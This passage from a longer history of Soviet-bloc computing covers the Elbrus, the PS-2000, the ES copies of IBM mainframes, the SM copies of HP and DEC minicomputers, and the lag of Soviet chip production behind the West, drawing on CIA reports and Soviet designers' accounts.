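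The Estonian Academy of Sciences had one of the worst experiences with the Elbrus-1. In 1978 it announced that it would have one by the end of 1980. Only some of the parts had arrived by the end of 1981, and the computer finally ran in 1986, after a cooling station was bought from Finland. It had about 70 megabytes of disk and drum storage, and few people used it. Wolcott considers this an extreme case and says important customers with good maintenance staff had some success with the Elbrus-1.

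### PS-2000 and M-10: speed from many processors

Another way to compensate for poor components was to run many modest processors at the same time. Mikhail Kartsev's M-10 had eight processors working in step and performed over five million operations a second. Kartsev described it publicly in 1979, and the CIA thought it might have been the most powerful computer in the Soviet Union for a time. He died in 1983, and Goodman and colleagues had heard little about the machine since.

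The PS-2000 had a larger effect. Engineers at the Institute of Control Problems in Moscow and a computer institute in Severodonetsk, Ukraine, took the idea from two American machines of 1972, the ILLIAC IV and the STARAN. A single control unit sent the same instruction to as many as 64 processors, each of which applied it to different data. This design suits oil exploration, where a computer repeats the same calculation on many recordings of echoes from underground rock.

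The Soviet press gave the PS-2000's speed as 200 million operations a second. CIA analysts did not believe it, and found more realistic a Soviet article that said the machine had halved the time for one modelling problem. Wolcott's technical data make sense of both figures. Each processor needed 320 billionths of a second for one cycle, so the top speed depended on how many cycles an operation took:

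| Operation | Cycles | Top speed with 64 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of 24-bit numbers | 1 | 200 million a second |
| Floating-point operation, 24 bits | 3 | 67 million a second |
| Floating-point addition, 48 bits | about 143 | 1.4 million a second |

The advertised speed was achievable for simple, low-precision arithmetic. Seismic work needed only 24 bits of precision, but calculations that needed 48 bits ran more than 100 times slower than advertised. Slow disks also limited performance. In the early versions, they could deliver about 1.2 million bytes a second to channels that could take 14.4 million.

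Within these limits the PS-2000 was a success. The designers secured funding in 1976, and the factory began series production in 1981 and made about 200 by 1989. The engineers belonged to the same association as the factory, and they built the machine almost entirely from chips already in production. Its processors were identical, which made them easier to manufacture. It cost several hundred thousand roubles, while an Elbrus cost several million. The timing also helped, because in the late 1970s the Soviet leadership started a crash programme to develop Siberian oil and gas.

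American export controls also helped the PS-2000. Control Data had been selling computers to the Soviet oil and gas industry, but those sales stopped after Washington tightened its rules in 1980. A. S. Nabatov, one of the PS-2000's leading engineers, told Wolcott that without the restrictions "perhaps we would not have had any customers." The project was already four years old by 1980, so the controls enlarged the market for a machine that Soviet engineers were already building. The case therefore only partly supports the view that denying a country technology leads it to develop substitutes.

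### Parts, software or customers

In 1980 the Soviet Union also began work on the Elektronika SSBIS, known as the "Red Cray" and largely an imitation of the Cray-1. V. A. Mel'nikov, the chief engineer of the BESM-6, led the team. The Elbrus-2 was largely an original design, but both machines needed new chips.

| Machine | Design | Parts | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS-2000 | Original, with ideas from the ILLIAC IV | Existing | Started 1976, series production 1981 |
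| PS-2100, its successor | Original | New chips | Started 1982, took at least half as long again to develop |
| Elbrus-2 | Original, with ideas from Burroughs | New chips | Started about 1970, series production 1987 |
| Elektronika SSBIS | Modelled on the Cray-1 | New chips | Started 1980, first prototype 1989 |

In these four cases, the need for new parts explains the delays better than the choice between copying and original design. The Red Cray took nine years to reach a prototype even though its engineers knew what they were trying to build. But existing parts did not guarantee success. The PS-3000, a process-control computer from the same two institutes, also used them but took much longer to develop than the PS-2000. The factory made only about ten, partly because few customers wanted it.

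The Elbrus had willing customers. Some held off buying another ITMVT machine, the AS-6, because the institute had told them the Elbrus was coming soon. Its software was not the main problem either. The designers wrote all of it in a high-level language, so they could move it from the Elbrus-1 to the Elbrus-2 by recompiling. However, the CIA suspected that the operating system had trouble with more than two processors.

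There is strong reason to doubt that a Soviet-designed family of business computers would have beaten the IBM copies. It would have depended on the same electronics ministry for its chips and lacked IBM's software. It would probably have used the same disks too, since the Elbrus itself used those made for the ES computers. The evidence is imperfect, because the Elbrus was unusually ambitious and a business computer could have used older, more reliable parts, as the PS-2000 did. The Urals came closest to a Soviet-designed business computer and did badly, but they had far fewer resources than the ES programme, which involved some 70 factories and 300,000 technicians and workers at its launch.

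The BESM-6 is the best argument for developing Soviet designs instead of copying IBM. Its design stayed in production for about 14 years, so thousands of programmers worked on it and it became the first Soviet computer with a full range of software. A Soviet-designed business computer might have built up a software library in the same way. But the planners had little to start from, and they hoped to meet their most urgent data-processing needs by 1975.

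## How the Soviet bloc built its copies of IBM mainframes

By 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies had agreed that their ES computers would run IBM's programs, but they still had to build the machines from their own parts. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) compares the machines with IBM's at each level, from the instructions programmers used down to the transistors inside the chips. The designs matched closely at the instruction level but only loosely at the transistor level. No ES computer matched any IBM model in both arithmetic speed and memory. Goodman likewise regards the family as a functional copy.

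### Instructions and microcode

A computer can carry out a fixed list of basic instructions, such as adding two numbers or moving one to another place in memory. The ES designers copied IBM's entire list and stored data in the same formats. This was legal because, as Przhijalkovskiy explains in his history on computer-museum.ru, patents protect a particular way of building a computer but not its architecture. The designers even obtained patents on their own machines in leading Western countries.

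Most of these computers carried out an instruction by following a stored list of smaller steps, called microcode. To multiply, for example, a processor might fetch a number, add it to a running total, shift the result and repeat. Microcode let IBM sell small and large computers that ran the same programs, because each model could use different steps to carry out the same instruction.

IBM's microcode was practically useless to the Soviet bloc. IBM had written it for hybrid circuits, which combined separate components in one module. The ES computers used integrated circuits, which have all their components on one chip and worked at different speeds from the hybrid circuits. CIA analysts suspected that the designers of the ES-1020, the smallest Soviet model, had tried IBM's microcode anyway, and that this might explain why the first machines failed. Goodman reports that the first small batch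 was back at the Minsk factory for redesign within two months. After delivery, some customers still needed a programmer to correct the code that controlled the flow of data to disks and printers.

Soviet engineers eventually wrote new microcode for each model, which was supposed to give the same results as IBM's by a different route but did not always do so. Hungarian engineers tried to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 and failed.

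### Chips

For most models, the designers used Soviet logic chips of the 155 series, modelled on the 7400 series from Texas Instruments. The Soviet chips had the same pin arrangement and nominally the same performance. The first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones.

One transistor in the circuit tended to saturate, which made it slow to switch off. American manufacturers fixed this by adding gold to a precise part of the chip. Soviet factories added an extra transistor instead, either because they could not place the gold precisely or because they had borrowed an older American design. The CIA analysts judged from the altered circuit that Soviet manufacturing methods were five to seven years behind. Engineers could work out the circuit from a sample but not the process for making it, which fits the Bucy group's low opinion of reverse engineering.

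The 155 chips were also scarce and unreliable. According to Przhijalkovskiy, they performed half as well as the American originals and often failed because the chemical industry could not supply a stable plastic for sealing them. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reports that few of the chips produced before 1974 worked and that the military took the best of them.

A Polish computer gives some idea of how much this mattered. Engineers at the Elwro factory in Wrocław designed the ES-1032 outside the joint programme and built it with genuine Texas Instruments chips. Przhijalkovskiy gives its specifications alongside those of two Soviet machines that used the same architecture:

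| | ES-1022 (Soviet) | ES-1032 (Polish) | ES-1033 (Soviet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development finished | 1975 | 1974 | 1976 |
| Operations a second | 80,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Power supply | 25 kVA | 23 kVA | 40 kVA |
| Floor space | 108 m² | 80 m² | 120 m² |
| Cabinets for processor, memory and data channels | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The Polish machine was more than twice as fast as the ES-1022 and used slightly less power. It was nearly as fast as the ES-1033, which came two years later and needed much more power and space. Przhijalkovskiy concludes that only component quality could explain the difference. That is mostly right, though the Poles had advantages besides the logic chips. They used memory chips while Soviet designers still relied on ferrite cores, tiny magnetic rings threaded on wires, and they ignored the programme's standard circuit board sizes.

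Soviet designers could not follow the Polish example, because the Defence Ministry and the military industries banned foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent. The dispute over whether to admit the ES-1032 to the family reached the State Planning Committee. The Poles won, but the Soviet Union never imported the machine.

### Operating systems and programs

An operating system loads programs, divides memory among them and controls the disks and printers. IBM's two main operating systems for the System/360 were DOS/360 and the more powerful OS/360. The bloc adapted both and called its versions DOS ES and OS ES. These had all the major features of the originals, and the factories supplied them with the computers from 1973.

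Western experts cited by the CIA estimated that adapting IBM's software took about as long as IBM had needed to write it, and Goodman came to the same conclusion. The work was slow because every difference between an ES computer and an IBM machine could cause a fault, and someone had to find and correct each one. Soviet programmers also had little experience of assembling and testing such large systems, which is hard to learn from documents. Managers struggled to motivate young programmers, who found the work tedious.

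The programmers left the commands and messages in English. This saved them effort but made the computers harder to operate, and some operators had to work with an English dictionary beside them.

Copying IBM's mainframes meant the bloc's programmers knew from the start that the finished design would work. It also let them use software on which, by Goodman's estimate, IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of man-years.

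Customers used less IBM software than the planners had hoped. The CIA found in 1977 that many IBM programs needed more memory or disk space than the ES computers had, and that others suited American institutions but not Soviet ones. Most of the programs then running on ES computers were rewritten versions of programs for the Minsk-32, an older Soviet machine. The Minsk designers later produced a version of DOS that could run Minsk-32 programs directly.

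It is unclear how original the later software was. Przhijalkovskiy calls DOS-3.1, which Czechoslovak and Hungarian programmers wrote for the second series, "absolutely original". The CIA analysts considered the Czechoslovak DOS-3 similar to IBM's DOS/VS and reported that its developers were testing it on an IBM 370/125. They also found that Soviet programmers had translated IBM's system software without significantly improving it.

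### Why documents helped more than captured machines

The bloc's designers had IBM computers to study. The Soviet Union secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360 machines in the mid-to-late 1960s, and East Germany obtained at least major parts of one. Western governments approved the sale of others to Eastern Europe. Yet CIA analysts concluded in 1980 that IBM's technical information, both public and confidential, had helped the designers more than the hardware had.

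The trouble with microcode and chips helps to explain this. Tracing the wiring of a captured System/360 showed an engineer how to build a computer from hybrid circuits, which Soviet designers were not using, but a manual described what each instruction had to do, whatever circuits carried it out. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) points out that having a machine to inspect probably made it quicker to build a prototype but did not reduce the work of getting from the laboratory to mass production.

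IBM's manuals and software were also hard to withhold, because thousands of customers around the world needed them. Soviet-bloc owners of legally purchased IBM computers could join SHARE, a group in which IBM's customers exchanged programs. Goodman thought the West had no effective way to keep this material from the bloc, and that a serious attempt would have harmed the United States more than the Soviet Union.

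Przhijalkovskiy remembers the early years differently and says the designers lacked both proper documents and working IBM machines. He had some reason to stress the difficulties his engineers had overcome, but material held by an intelligence service or a rival ministry may also have been slow to reach the designers.

The bloc could rely on IBM's documents only while IBM published them. In the 1970s IBM began moving parts of its operating systems into microcode, which it kept secret. The CIA expected the bloc to respond by spying on IBM itself. The Soviet Union tried and failed to buy a general licence for the software of the System/370, the successor to the System/360. Przhijalkovskiy recalls that IBM's representatives came to Moscow in 1975 and 1976 and showed interest in working with the radio ministry. IBM failed to get approval from the US government, and the talks ended after the Soviet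 invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

### The ES-1040 and the ES-1050

East Germany's ES-1040 was the best of the early machines and somewhat faster than the IBM 360/50, its nearest equivalent. It ran an unmodified IBM operating system and ordinary applications without any problems. An American manufacturer examined one and found it highly reliable.

CIA analysts changed their minds about how the East Germans had built their machine. In 1977 they believed that the engineers had taken an IBM computer apart, measured the pieces and tried to copy its layout and components as well as its architecture. They estimated that a prototype required at least 7,000 man-years of work. The 1980 study draws on an examination of a circuit board, which did not appear to be a copy of any Western board. Its connectors were as good as the best American ones but did not appear to be copies either. The processor's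 method of queuing instructions also did not seem to come from any comparable Western machine.

The later account, which rests on better evidence, suggests that the ES-1040 succeeded because East German engineers were good at designing and making electronics. It makes it less likely that dismantling an IBM machine was the main reason. The engineers also had help from West German firms and could use some Western components. The board had room for 72 chips, more than most American boards, but this made it expensive and probably lowered the yield.

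The ES-1050 was a much larger Soviet model, intended to match the IBM 360/65. Its designers chose emitter-coupled logic, circuits that switch very fast but give off a lot of heat. The CIA analysts thought the designers may have had no choice, because Soviet factories could not make the cooler type used in the smaller models run fast enough. The machine overheated, and it was still much slower than any American computer built with the same type of circuit. Some customers' machines reportedly barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

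The ES-1050's circuit boards made matters worse. They had 12 layers of wiring stacked together, while American designers seldom used more than four for a similar number of these components. Each extra layer adds a chance of a flaw that spoils the whole board. Western journals had widely praised multilayer boards, and the Soviet designers may not have realised that American engineers had since lost enthusiasm for them because too many came out faulty. The designers could rely on published research for IBM's instruction set, which was a finished product, but it was a poor guide to manufacturing ideas that nobody had yet proved in a factory.

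The next model up, the ES-1060, had similar overheating problems. The planners moved it from the first series of ES computers to the second, and it entered production only in the late 1970s.

### Who built what

The Soviet Union designed most of the computers, and its allies each took on a model and some of the peripherals, such as disks, tape drives and printers. The table combines details from Goodman, Przhijalkovskiy and the CIA's reports.

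| Country | Computers in the first series | Peripherals it specialised in |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | ES-1020 (Minsk), ES-1030 (Yerevan and Kazan), ES-1050 (Moscow) | A wide range |
| East Germany | ES-1040 | Tape drives |
| Bulgaria | ES-1020, with Soviet help | Disk drives |
| Hungary | ES-1010, based on a licensed French design | Graphics and remote data equipment |
| Czechoslovakia | ES-1021, its own design with some IBM features | Console typewriters and optical readers |
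| Poland | One ES-1030 prototype, later the ES-1032 | Line printers |

The Hungarian and Czechoslovak computers were not fully compatible with the rest. Their governments had wanted other designs and would cooperate only if these computers were included. The CIA noted that the Czechoslovak machine found few buyers even at home, and Goodman knew of none that had left the country.

The allies mattered more than their output suggests. They had closer contact with Western firms, and their disks and printers filled gaps in Soviet production. Almost every ES installation that outsiders could inspect had equipment from several countries. Some of this equipment depended on Western parts. Bulgaria became the bloc's main supplier of disk drives, but between 1972 and 1974 it bought, legally and illegally, large numbers of Western recording heads, the most difficult part of the drive.

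Cooperation worked when a project could be split into separate pieces. Przhijalkovskiy says attempts to put engineers from several countries in one team mostly failed. The countries also had no agreed exchange rates for such goods, so they argued at length over prices and sometimes settled them only under Soviet pressure. By the 1980s some of the allies were losing interest.

### Output and cost

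Soviet officials never published a production target for the ES computers. In 1971 Mikhail Rakovskiy, the senior planner in charge of the joint programme, hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 would be available during the five-year plan for 1971–75. The CIA estimated that the whole bloc built about 1,700:

| Year | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES computers built | 10 | 40 | 206 | 559 | 886 |

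The analysts were confident of their figures up to 1974 but less sure of 1975. By their count, the bloc built 11 to 14 per cent of the number Rakovskiy had suggested. Goodman thought output might have reached a third of the plan. If the CIA's count is right, that would put the target at around 5,000. Rakovskiy's total may have included other new Soviet computers. The bloc fell far short by either measure. Its output over five years was also only about a twentieth of the number of System/360 machines IBM had made by 1970.

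The CIA had foreseen the problem in 1973. It calculated that 3,000 small ES computers would need 50 to 60 million integrated circuits and 10,000 disk drives. In 1972 the Soviet Union produced hardly any disk drives and 30 to 40 million circuits, which were also needed for military equipment and other computers. Assembling the processors would take four plants the size of the one in Minsk, the largest in the country.

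The computers that did reach customers were slower than planned, and most had only a quarter of the intended memory. These are the CIA's figures from 1977:

| Model | Planned speed (operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Usual memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010 | 10,000 | 5,000–7,000 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020 | 20,000 | 15,000–17,000 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030 | 100,000 | 60,000–70,000 | 512 | 128 |
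| ES-1040 | 380,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 1,024 | 256 |

The shortage of memory did more damage than the lack of speed, because a program that does not fit in memory may not run at all, while a slow computer still finishes the job. This was one reason the Soviet bloc could not run much of IBM's software.

Output rose later but never reached the level the planners had wanted. The CIA believed they had hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975. According to Przhijalkovskiy, Soviet factories produced 800 to 1,200 a year in the 1980s.

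The programme was expensive. In 1967 the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn, whose commission had recommended IBM's architecture, expected development to cost 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate. IBM's own programme cost about $5 billion. This comparison is rough, because the official rate is a poor guide to real costs and Dorodnitsyn made his forecast before most of the work had begun. Comparing prices within the Soviet Union is more reliable. An ES-1020 cost 525,000 roubles, over 60 per cent more than a Minsk-32 with roughly the same computing power.

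The Defence Ministry insisted that every ES computer survive shocks of 15 times the force of gravity, which made the machines heavier and more expensive. Przhijalkovskiy complains that the military bought no more than a fifth of them, so civilian customers paid for toughness they did not need.

### Was the lag growing?

IBM began delivering the System/360 in 1965, and the first ES computers reached customers in 1972. The second ES series, modelled on the System/370, followed its original after a similar gap. From these gaps, the CIA estimated in 1985 that both series lagged by seven to eight years, or 11 to 12 after adjustment. The extra four years are plausible, given the first series' low output and missing memory.

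Peripherals were often further behind. The Soviet Union announced a disk drive that held 200 million characters about ten years after IBM had introduced one, and four years after Bulgaria had started making them in small numbers. The CIA put the gap in tape drives at 18 years, because the bloc's best in 1984 matched a model that IBM had released in 1966. But that figure measures how old the technology was, not how long after IBM the bloc first delivered it. Przhijalkovskiy also describes denser Soviet and Bulgarian tape drives on show in Moscow in 1979.

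Design ideas reached the Soviet bloc much faster than hardware. The ES-1033 of the mid-1970s linked its main parts through a shared channel only a couple of years after Western makers of IBM-compatible computers began doing so. The second series, by contrast, initially used ferrite-core memory, which IBM had begun replacing with chips in 1971. The CIA did not expect the Soviet models to have memory chips until late 1980.

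In 1980 the CIA predicted that the gap between Soviet-bloc and Western computers would widen. It expected the bloc in the late 1980s to be using general-purpose computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which would put it about 15 years behind. It thought the bloc would keep its existing designs for about seven years to recover its investment, while IBM moved on to newer ones.

Measured by first deliveries, the lag does not appear to have grown in the years that followed. The CIA put it at seven to eight years in 1985, close to its earlier figure of about seven, and again forecast that it would grow. The analysts suspected that the third series, which appeared in 1983 and 1984, copied IBM machines from the late 1970s. If so, the lag had not increased. But the prediction was about the computers in use, and old machines stay in service long after new ones appear.

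Designers of the third series wanted large-scale integrated circuits, which put many more logic gates on each chip. The electronics industry resisted making them because each computer needed hundreds of types in small quantities, which the factories could not produce at a profit. The first machines in the series therefore used the same family of medium-density chips as the second series. Przhijalkovskiy believed that this decision made the Soviet Union's growing technological inferiority inevitable, although the designers saw no other way to stay compatible with IBM.

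### What users gained

The ES computers were a large improvement on what Soviet customers had used before. Goodman describes earlier card readers that jammed and crushed cards so often that they were out of action half the time. Magnetic tapes had been so unreliable that users constantly made spare copies. The ES computers brought disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters into general use for the first time, and customers also connected ES peripherals to other computers.

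Users of the ES computers also received far more software from the manufacturer. They could write programs in Fortran, Cobol and other languages that did not require detailed knowledge of the processor. A program written at one installation was more likely to run at another, which encouraged publishers and teachers to invest in the subject. Soviet publishers had once considered 10,000 copies a large printing for a programming textbook, but books on the ES computers came out in editions of 50,000 to 100,000.

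A national organisation now installed and repaired the machines and trained staff, which customers had once done themselves. The larger market also kept good models in production. Przhijalkovskiy reports that the Minsk factory sold 566 units of the ES-1061, an improved ES-1060, between 1983 and 1988. Sales of the BESM-6, the most admired Soviet design, had totalled 454 in about 16 years.

Soviet users still got less work out of their computers than Western users did. The CIA found that Soviet computers ran for 11 to 12 hours a day, while Western firms considered at least 16 to 18 necessary to justify the expense, and that the Soviet machines needed 150 to 200 per cent more staff. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* also complained, in a 1973 article titled "At one-third of capacity: why computer efficiency is low", which is cited in Davis and Goodman's *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*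 (1978).

The benefits also reached only a small part of the economy. The CIA expected about 5,000 ES computers to be in use in the Soviet Union by 1980, which would leave more than 95 per cent of the country's 50,000 industrial enterprises without one. Building more would not have been enough, since by 1979, in Goodman's judgement, the Soviet Union was already producing more computers than it could properly support.

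## Copies of DEC minicomputers and American chips

Factories and laboratories wanted computers smaller and cheaper than mainframes to control furnaces, record experiments and design circuits. The leading American makers of these minicomputers included Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and Hewlett-Packard (HP). The Soviet bloc started its own family, the SM computers, in 1974 and put the Institute of Electronic Control Machines in Moscow in charge. More than thirty institutes and factories in eight countries took part. Filinov's *System of Minicomputers SM (mid-range computers SM)* describes the project from the designers' point of view. He helped lead the work on the SM-3 and SM-4, so he knows the machines well and is inclined to defend them.

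### HP's design without HP's programs

The SM-1 and SM-2 followed HP's 2100 minicomputer but could not run its software. The CIA called them "unusual examples of Soviet plagiarism" because access to software was usually a main reason for copying a foreign architecture.

A 1980 Soviet book suggests an explanation. JPRS's *USSR Report* (1981), a US government translation of parts of the book, describes the SM-1 and SM-2 as successors to two older Soviet computers, the M-6000 and M-7000. The designers intended them mainly for customers who already had enough programs for those machines. These customers would have benefited less from compatibility with HP computers than from compatibility with their own older ones.

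HP's programs were probably also worth less to them than IBM's were to a mainframe owner, because engineers write much of a power station's control software specifically for that station. By Filinov's count, Soviet factories supplied more than 17,000 computers of this line, and over 10,000 of them controlled industrial processes. More than 100 were used at the Baikonur space launch site.

### Why the SM-3 and SM-4 could run DEC programs

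The SM-3 and SM-4 were modeled on DEC's PDP-11 and ran its programs unchanged, which required them to interpret every instruction exactly as a PDP-11 did.

The basic instructions on these machines were 16 bits long, which left little room to specify where to find the two numbers to add or compare. DEC solved this with eight registers, small fast stores inside the processor. Three bits select a register, and another three specify how to use its contents, for example as the number itself or as the address of the number in memory. Locating two numbers therefore takes 12 bits, which leaves four to identify the operation. The Soviet computers used the same layout.

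They also adopted DEC's "common bus", a single set of wires linking the processor, the memory and devices such as disk drives. The processor sent data to a disk controller the same way it wrote to memory, so it needed no special input and output instructions. This suited a programme spread over many factories, because a plant could design a new device to fit the bus without altering the processor.

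An SM-4 with enough memory could run RSX-11M, one of DEC's operating systems. Unix, which American programmers had written for DEC machines, was also available in the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Cuba were also making PDP-11 copies.

Boris Naumov, the chief designer, denied that the SM computers were copies. He argued that Soviet production technology differed from Western technology, so the machines did too. He wanted compatibility because without it Soviet computing would have had no access to the world's software. His account fairly describes a functional copy, but it may not cover every Soviet machine. The electronics ministry decided to develop and sell its own minicomputers, and a Soviet official said it had made "exact replicas" of DEC's.

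Soviet designers also had their own old programs to preserve. The SM-1600 combined an SM-4 processor with a second one that carried out the instructions of an earlier Soviet computer, the M-5000. ITMVT had done something similar for BESM-6 users with the Elbrus.

### Lags of three to nine years

The CIA estimated the general lag in 16-bit minicomputers at four to six years, and thought it would be several years longer if quality and quantity were counted. The lags for individual models varied more widely. In the table below, the first three lags are the CIA's estimates, and the dates for the SM-1420, the SM-1700 and the original SM-4 come from Filinov.

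| Soviet computer | Likely American model | Soviet series production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-4, original version | PDP-11/40 | From 1979 | 5 years |
| SM-4, later version | PDP-11/34A | By the early 1980s | 4 years |
| SM-1420 (also called SM-5) | PDP-11/44 | From 1983 | 3 years |
| SM-1700 | VAX-11/780 | From 1987 | 9 years |

The shortest lag may slightly understate how far behind the Soviet machines were. The analysts suspected that the SM-1420 was a PDP-11/44 without its cache, a small, fast memory that reduces the time the processor spends waiting for main memory. If so, the designers had left out one of the parts that made the original fast.

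The lag was longest for a new generation of machines. DEC's VAX handled 32 bits at a time and could run programs too large for its main memory. The first model, the 11/780, came out in 1978 and needed 23 circuit boards for its processor. The 11/750 needed four, and the CIA expected Soviet engineers to find it easier to copy. With fewer boards, there are fewer connections to trace and less to assemble and test. But a processor often fits on fewer boards because each chip does more, and engineers who cannot make such chips have to spread the circuits across more boards.

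In March 1985 the CIA expected a Soviet computer compatible with the VAX by the end of that year. Series production of the SM-1700 began in Lithuania in 1987, and the factories had made 3,000 by 1990. The nine-year lag would be shorter if measured from a later VAX.

Some of the minicomputers' apparent advantage over the ES mainframes, which lagged by seven to eight years, comes from how the lag is measured. The mainframe figure runs from the start of IBM's family to the start of the Soviet one, while the minicomputer figure compares each machine with a recent American model. DEC had been making PDP-11s for about a decade by the end of 1981, so the SM-3, which went into production in 1978, was roughly seven years late when measured the same way as the mainframes. The lag would be shorter if it were measured to the M-400, an earlier Soviet computer that may belong to the same family.

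### How many they built

In 1979 a Soviet official reported problems with "yield and reliability" on the SM production line. The managers hoped to solve them and build 1,000 computers a year by 1982, mostly SM-3s and SM-4s. DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed worldwide by the end of 1981. It had reached that total in about ten years, averaging about 10,000 a year, ten times what the Soviet managers hoped to build. A 1981 forecast for the Kiev plant was higher, but the CIA considered even that modest for the country's main minicomputer family.

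Output later rose well above 1,000 a year. Filinov counts more than 60,000 systems from 1974 to 1990 in *Mini-computers SM. Detailed review*, an average of nearly 4,000 a year. Between a fifth and a half of them were microcomputers, smaller machines built around a microprocessor. The total covers only designs from the Moscow institute, so it may leave out the 17,000 computers of the SM-1 and SM-2 line. Even with those added, the programme made fewer machines in 16 years than DEC had installed from just one of its computer families by 1981.

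The SM computers were also slower than their makers said. The Soviet book gives the SM-4's speed as 500,000 operations a second and other publications give 800,000, but the CIA thought 215,000 was more realistic.

Engineers could sometimes overcome the lack of speed for a narrow task. The Institute of Radio Engineering and Electronics needed the power of a supercomputer, which it did not have, to turn radar echoes into pictures of the surface of Venus. Together with Naumov's institute, it developed a special processor for the fast Fourier transform, the calculation that separates a signal into its frequencies, and attached it to an SM computer. This was enough because so much of the task consisted of repeating that one calculation.

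The electronics ministry's plan to sell its own minicomputers threatened the SM programme. The ministry for instruments and automation made the SM computers, but it relied on the electronics ministry for most and perhaps all of its chips. The CIA saw a risk of serious conflict if the supplier became a competitor.

### Soviet counterparts of American microprocessors

A microprocessor puts a computer's processor on one chip or a small set of chips. By late 1984 the CIA had identified 20 Soviet types. Many, probably most, followed American models, as did microprocessors in many non-communist countries. The pairings of Soviet and American chips below come from the CIA.

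| American chip | Soviet chip | Date of Soviet chip | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 3002 (bit-slice) | K589 | 1977 | 3 years |
| Intel 8080A | K580 | 1978 | 5 years |
| Texas Instruments SBP-0400 (bit-slice) | K582 | 1979 | 4 years |
| AMD 2901 (bit-slice) | K1804 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Motorola 10800 (bit-slice) | K1800 | 1982 | 7 years |
| Intel 8086 | K1810 | 1983 | 6 years |

The lags for the 8080A and 8086 imply that Intel introduced them in 1973 and 1977. The usual dates are 1974 and 1978, which would make each lag a year shorter.

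The choice of American chip for comparison affects the estimated Soviet lag more than a one-year dating error does. Soviet counterparts of the Intel 8085, 8086 and 8088 all appeared in 1983, with lags of seven, six and four years. The lags differ because Intel introduced the three chips at different times. The CIA's overall estimate of four to six years is therefore more useful than any single comparison.

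Soviet designers generally had to adapt American chip layouts to their own production methods, so the chips were not exact copies, though the K580 was close to Intel's 8080A. The designers could also design a microprocessor themselves, as an American firm's examination of a K587 showed in 1978.

Putting the chips into computers took more time. *The Family of Mini-computers SM (SM computers). Part I*, by Egorov and Prokhorov, describes two microcomputers built around them. Soviet factories had made about 12,000 SM-1803s, which used the K580, by 1990. The SM-1810 arrived three years after its processor, the K1810, and factories made about 18,000 of them from 1986 to 1993. The SM-1810's designers could use some imported chips if Soviet industry planned to make an equivalent. They used an Intel processor in the SM-1820, which they finished developing in 1990.

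### Why designers split a processor across several chips

Most of the 20 Soviet types were bit-slice chips, each of which handles only a few bits of every number. A designer could build a 16-bit processor from four 4-bit slices. A single-chip processor is cheaper, smaller and more reliable, but harder to manufacture. The CIA attributed the Soviet reliance on bit-slice chips to weaknesses in the country's chip-making during the 1970s and early 1980s.

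One flaw can ruin a whole chip, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If flaws fall at random on the silicon, and a chip has m of them on average, the share of chips with no flaws is

yield = e^(−m).

In an invented example, a complete processor might average two flaws in a poor factory and 0.2 in a good one. A chip a quarter of the size would average a quarter as many, which is why the two factories would choose differently.

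| | Poor factory | Good factory |
|---|---|---|
| Yield of full-size chips | 14% | 82% |
| Yield of quarter-size chips | 61% | 95% |
| Silicon used per working processor, made as one chip | 7.4 chip areas | 1.2 chip areas |
| Silicon used per working processor, made as four chips | 1.6 chip areas | 1.1 chip areas |

Splitting the processor saves the poor factory more than three-quarters of its silicon, because it can test each small chip and throw away only the bad ones. The good factory saves very little and would have to package four chips and wire them together. Signals also take longer to travel between chips than within one.

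Splitting the processor across several chips let a factory with poor yields still make working processors, but it did not reliably bring a Soviet counterpart out sooner. In the CIA's list, the lags run from three to seven years for bit-slice chips and from four to seven for Intel's single-chip processors.

### How low output kept yields down

Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, according to an American market research firm. The CIA, which had only fragmentary information, suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

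Low output also made yields harder to improve. Major American manufacturers attributed much of their high yield to their very large volume, which quickly showed them which production steps spoiled the most chips. Suppose a fault ruins one chip in a thousand. A factory that makes 10,000 chips a year will produce ten chips with that fault in a year. One that makes ten million, running around the clock, will produce ten in about nine hours. Its engineers can trace the cause, change the process and check the result long before engineers at the smaller factory have enough bad chips to notice a pattern.

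A factory with poor yields can get stuck, because its chips are scarce and expensive and fewer customers design products around them. The factory then makes fewer chips and learns more slowly how to raise its yields.

Soviet planners may have made this worse by producing so many types of chip. Even 600,000 chips divided among 20 types is only 30,000 of each, and what engineers learn from one production process may not help with another. The CIA, however, thought the planners had spread their resources judiciously, since a designer could choose a chip for its speed, low power, cost or resistance to radiation.

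The CIA believed that a turnkey plant or detailed know-how from the West or Japan would let the Soviet Union narrow a particular gap, at least for a while. Such help could fail for reasons outside the factory, as at the plated-wire plant in Yerevan, where poor Soviet metals held down output.

### Memory chips

Memory chips are easier to compare than processors, because the main measure of progress is how many bits a chip holds. The CIA estimated that the Soviets were three to five years behind, and at least several years further behind when production capacity and quality were included. Soviet users had adequate supplies of 16K chips, which hold about 16,000 bits, by mid-1980. Soviet factories were probably making samples of 64K chips by the early 1980s. In late 1984, American and Japanese firms were already producing 256K chips, but the analysts did not expect Soviet factories to produce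 them until late in the decade.

Kiel University's *Development and Production of a New Chip Generation* describes an industry in which a new generation of chips, with four times the capacity of the last, comes to market every three years. A follower L years behind therefore makes chips with 1/4^(L/3) of the leader's capacity, which is a quarter at a lag of three years and about a tenth at five.

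The Soviet lag in magnetic cores, the older form of memory, was also about five years, judging by how small the factories could make the rings. The switch to chips does not seem to have lengthened the lag in first production, but the same lag mattered more because chips improved so quickly.

### What East Germany paid for its own memory chips
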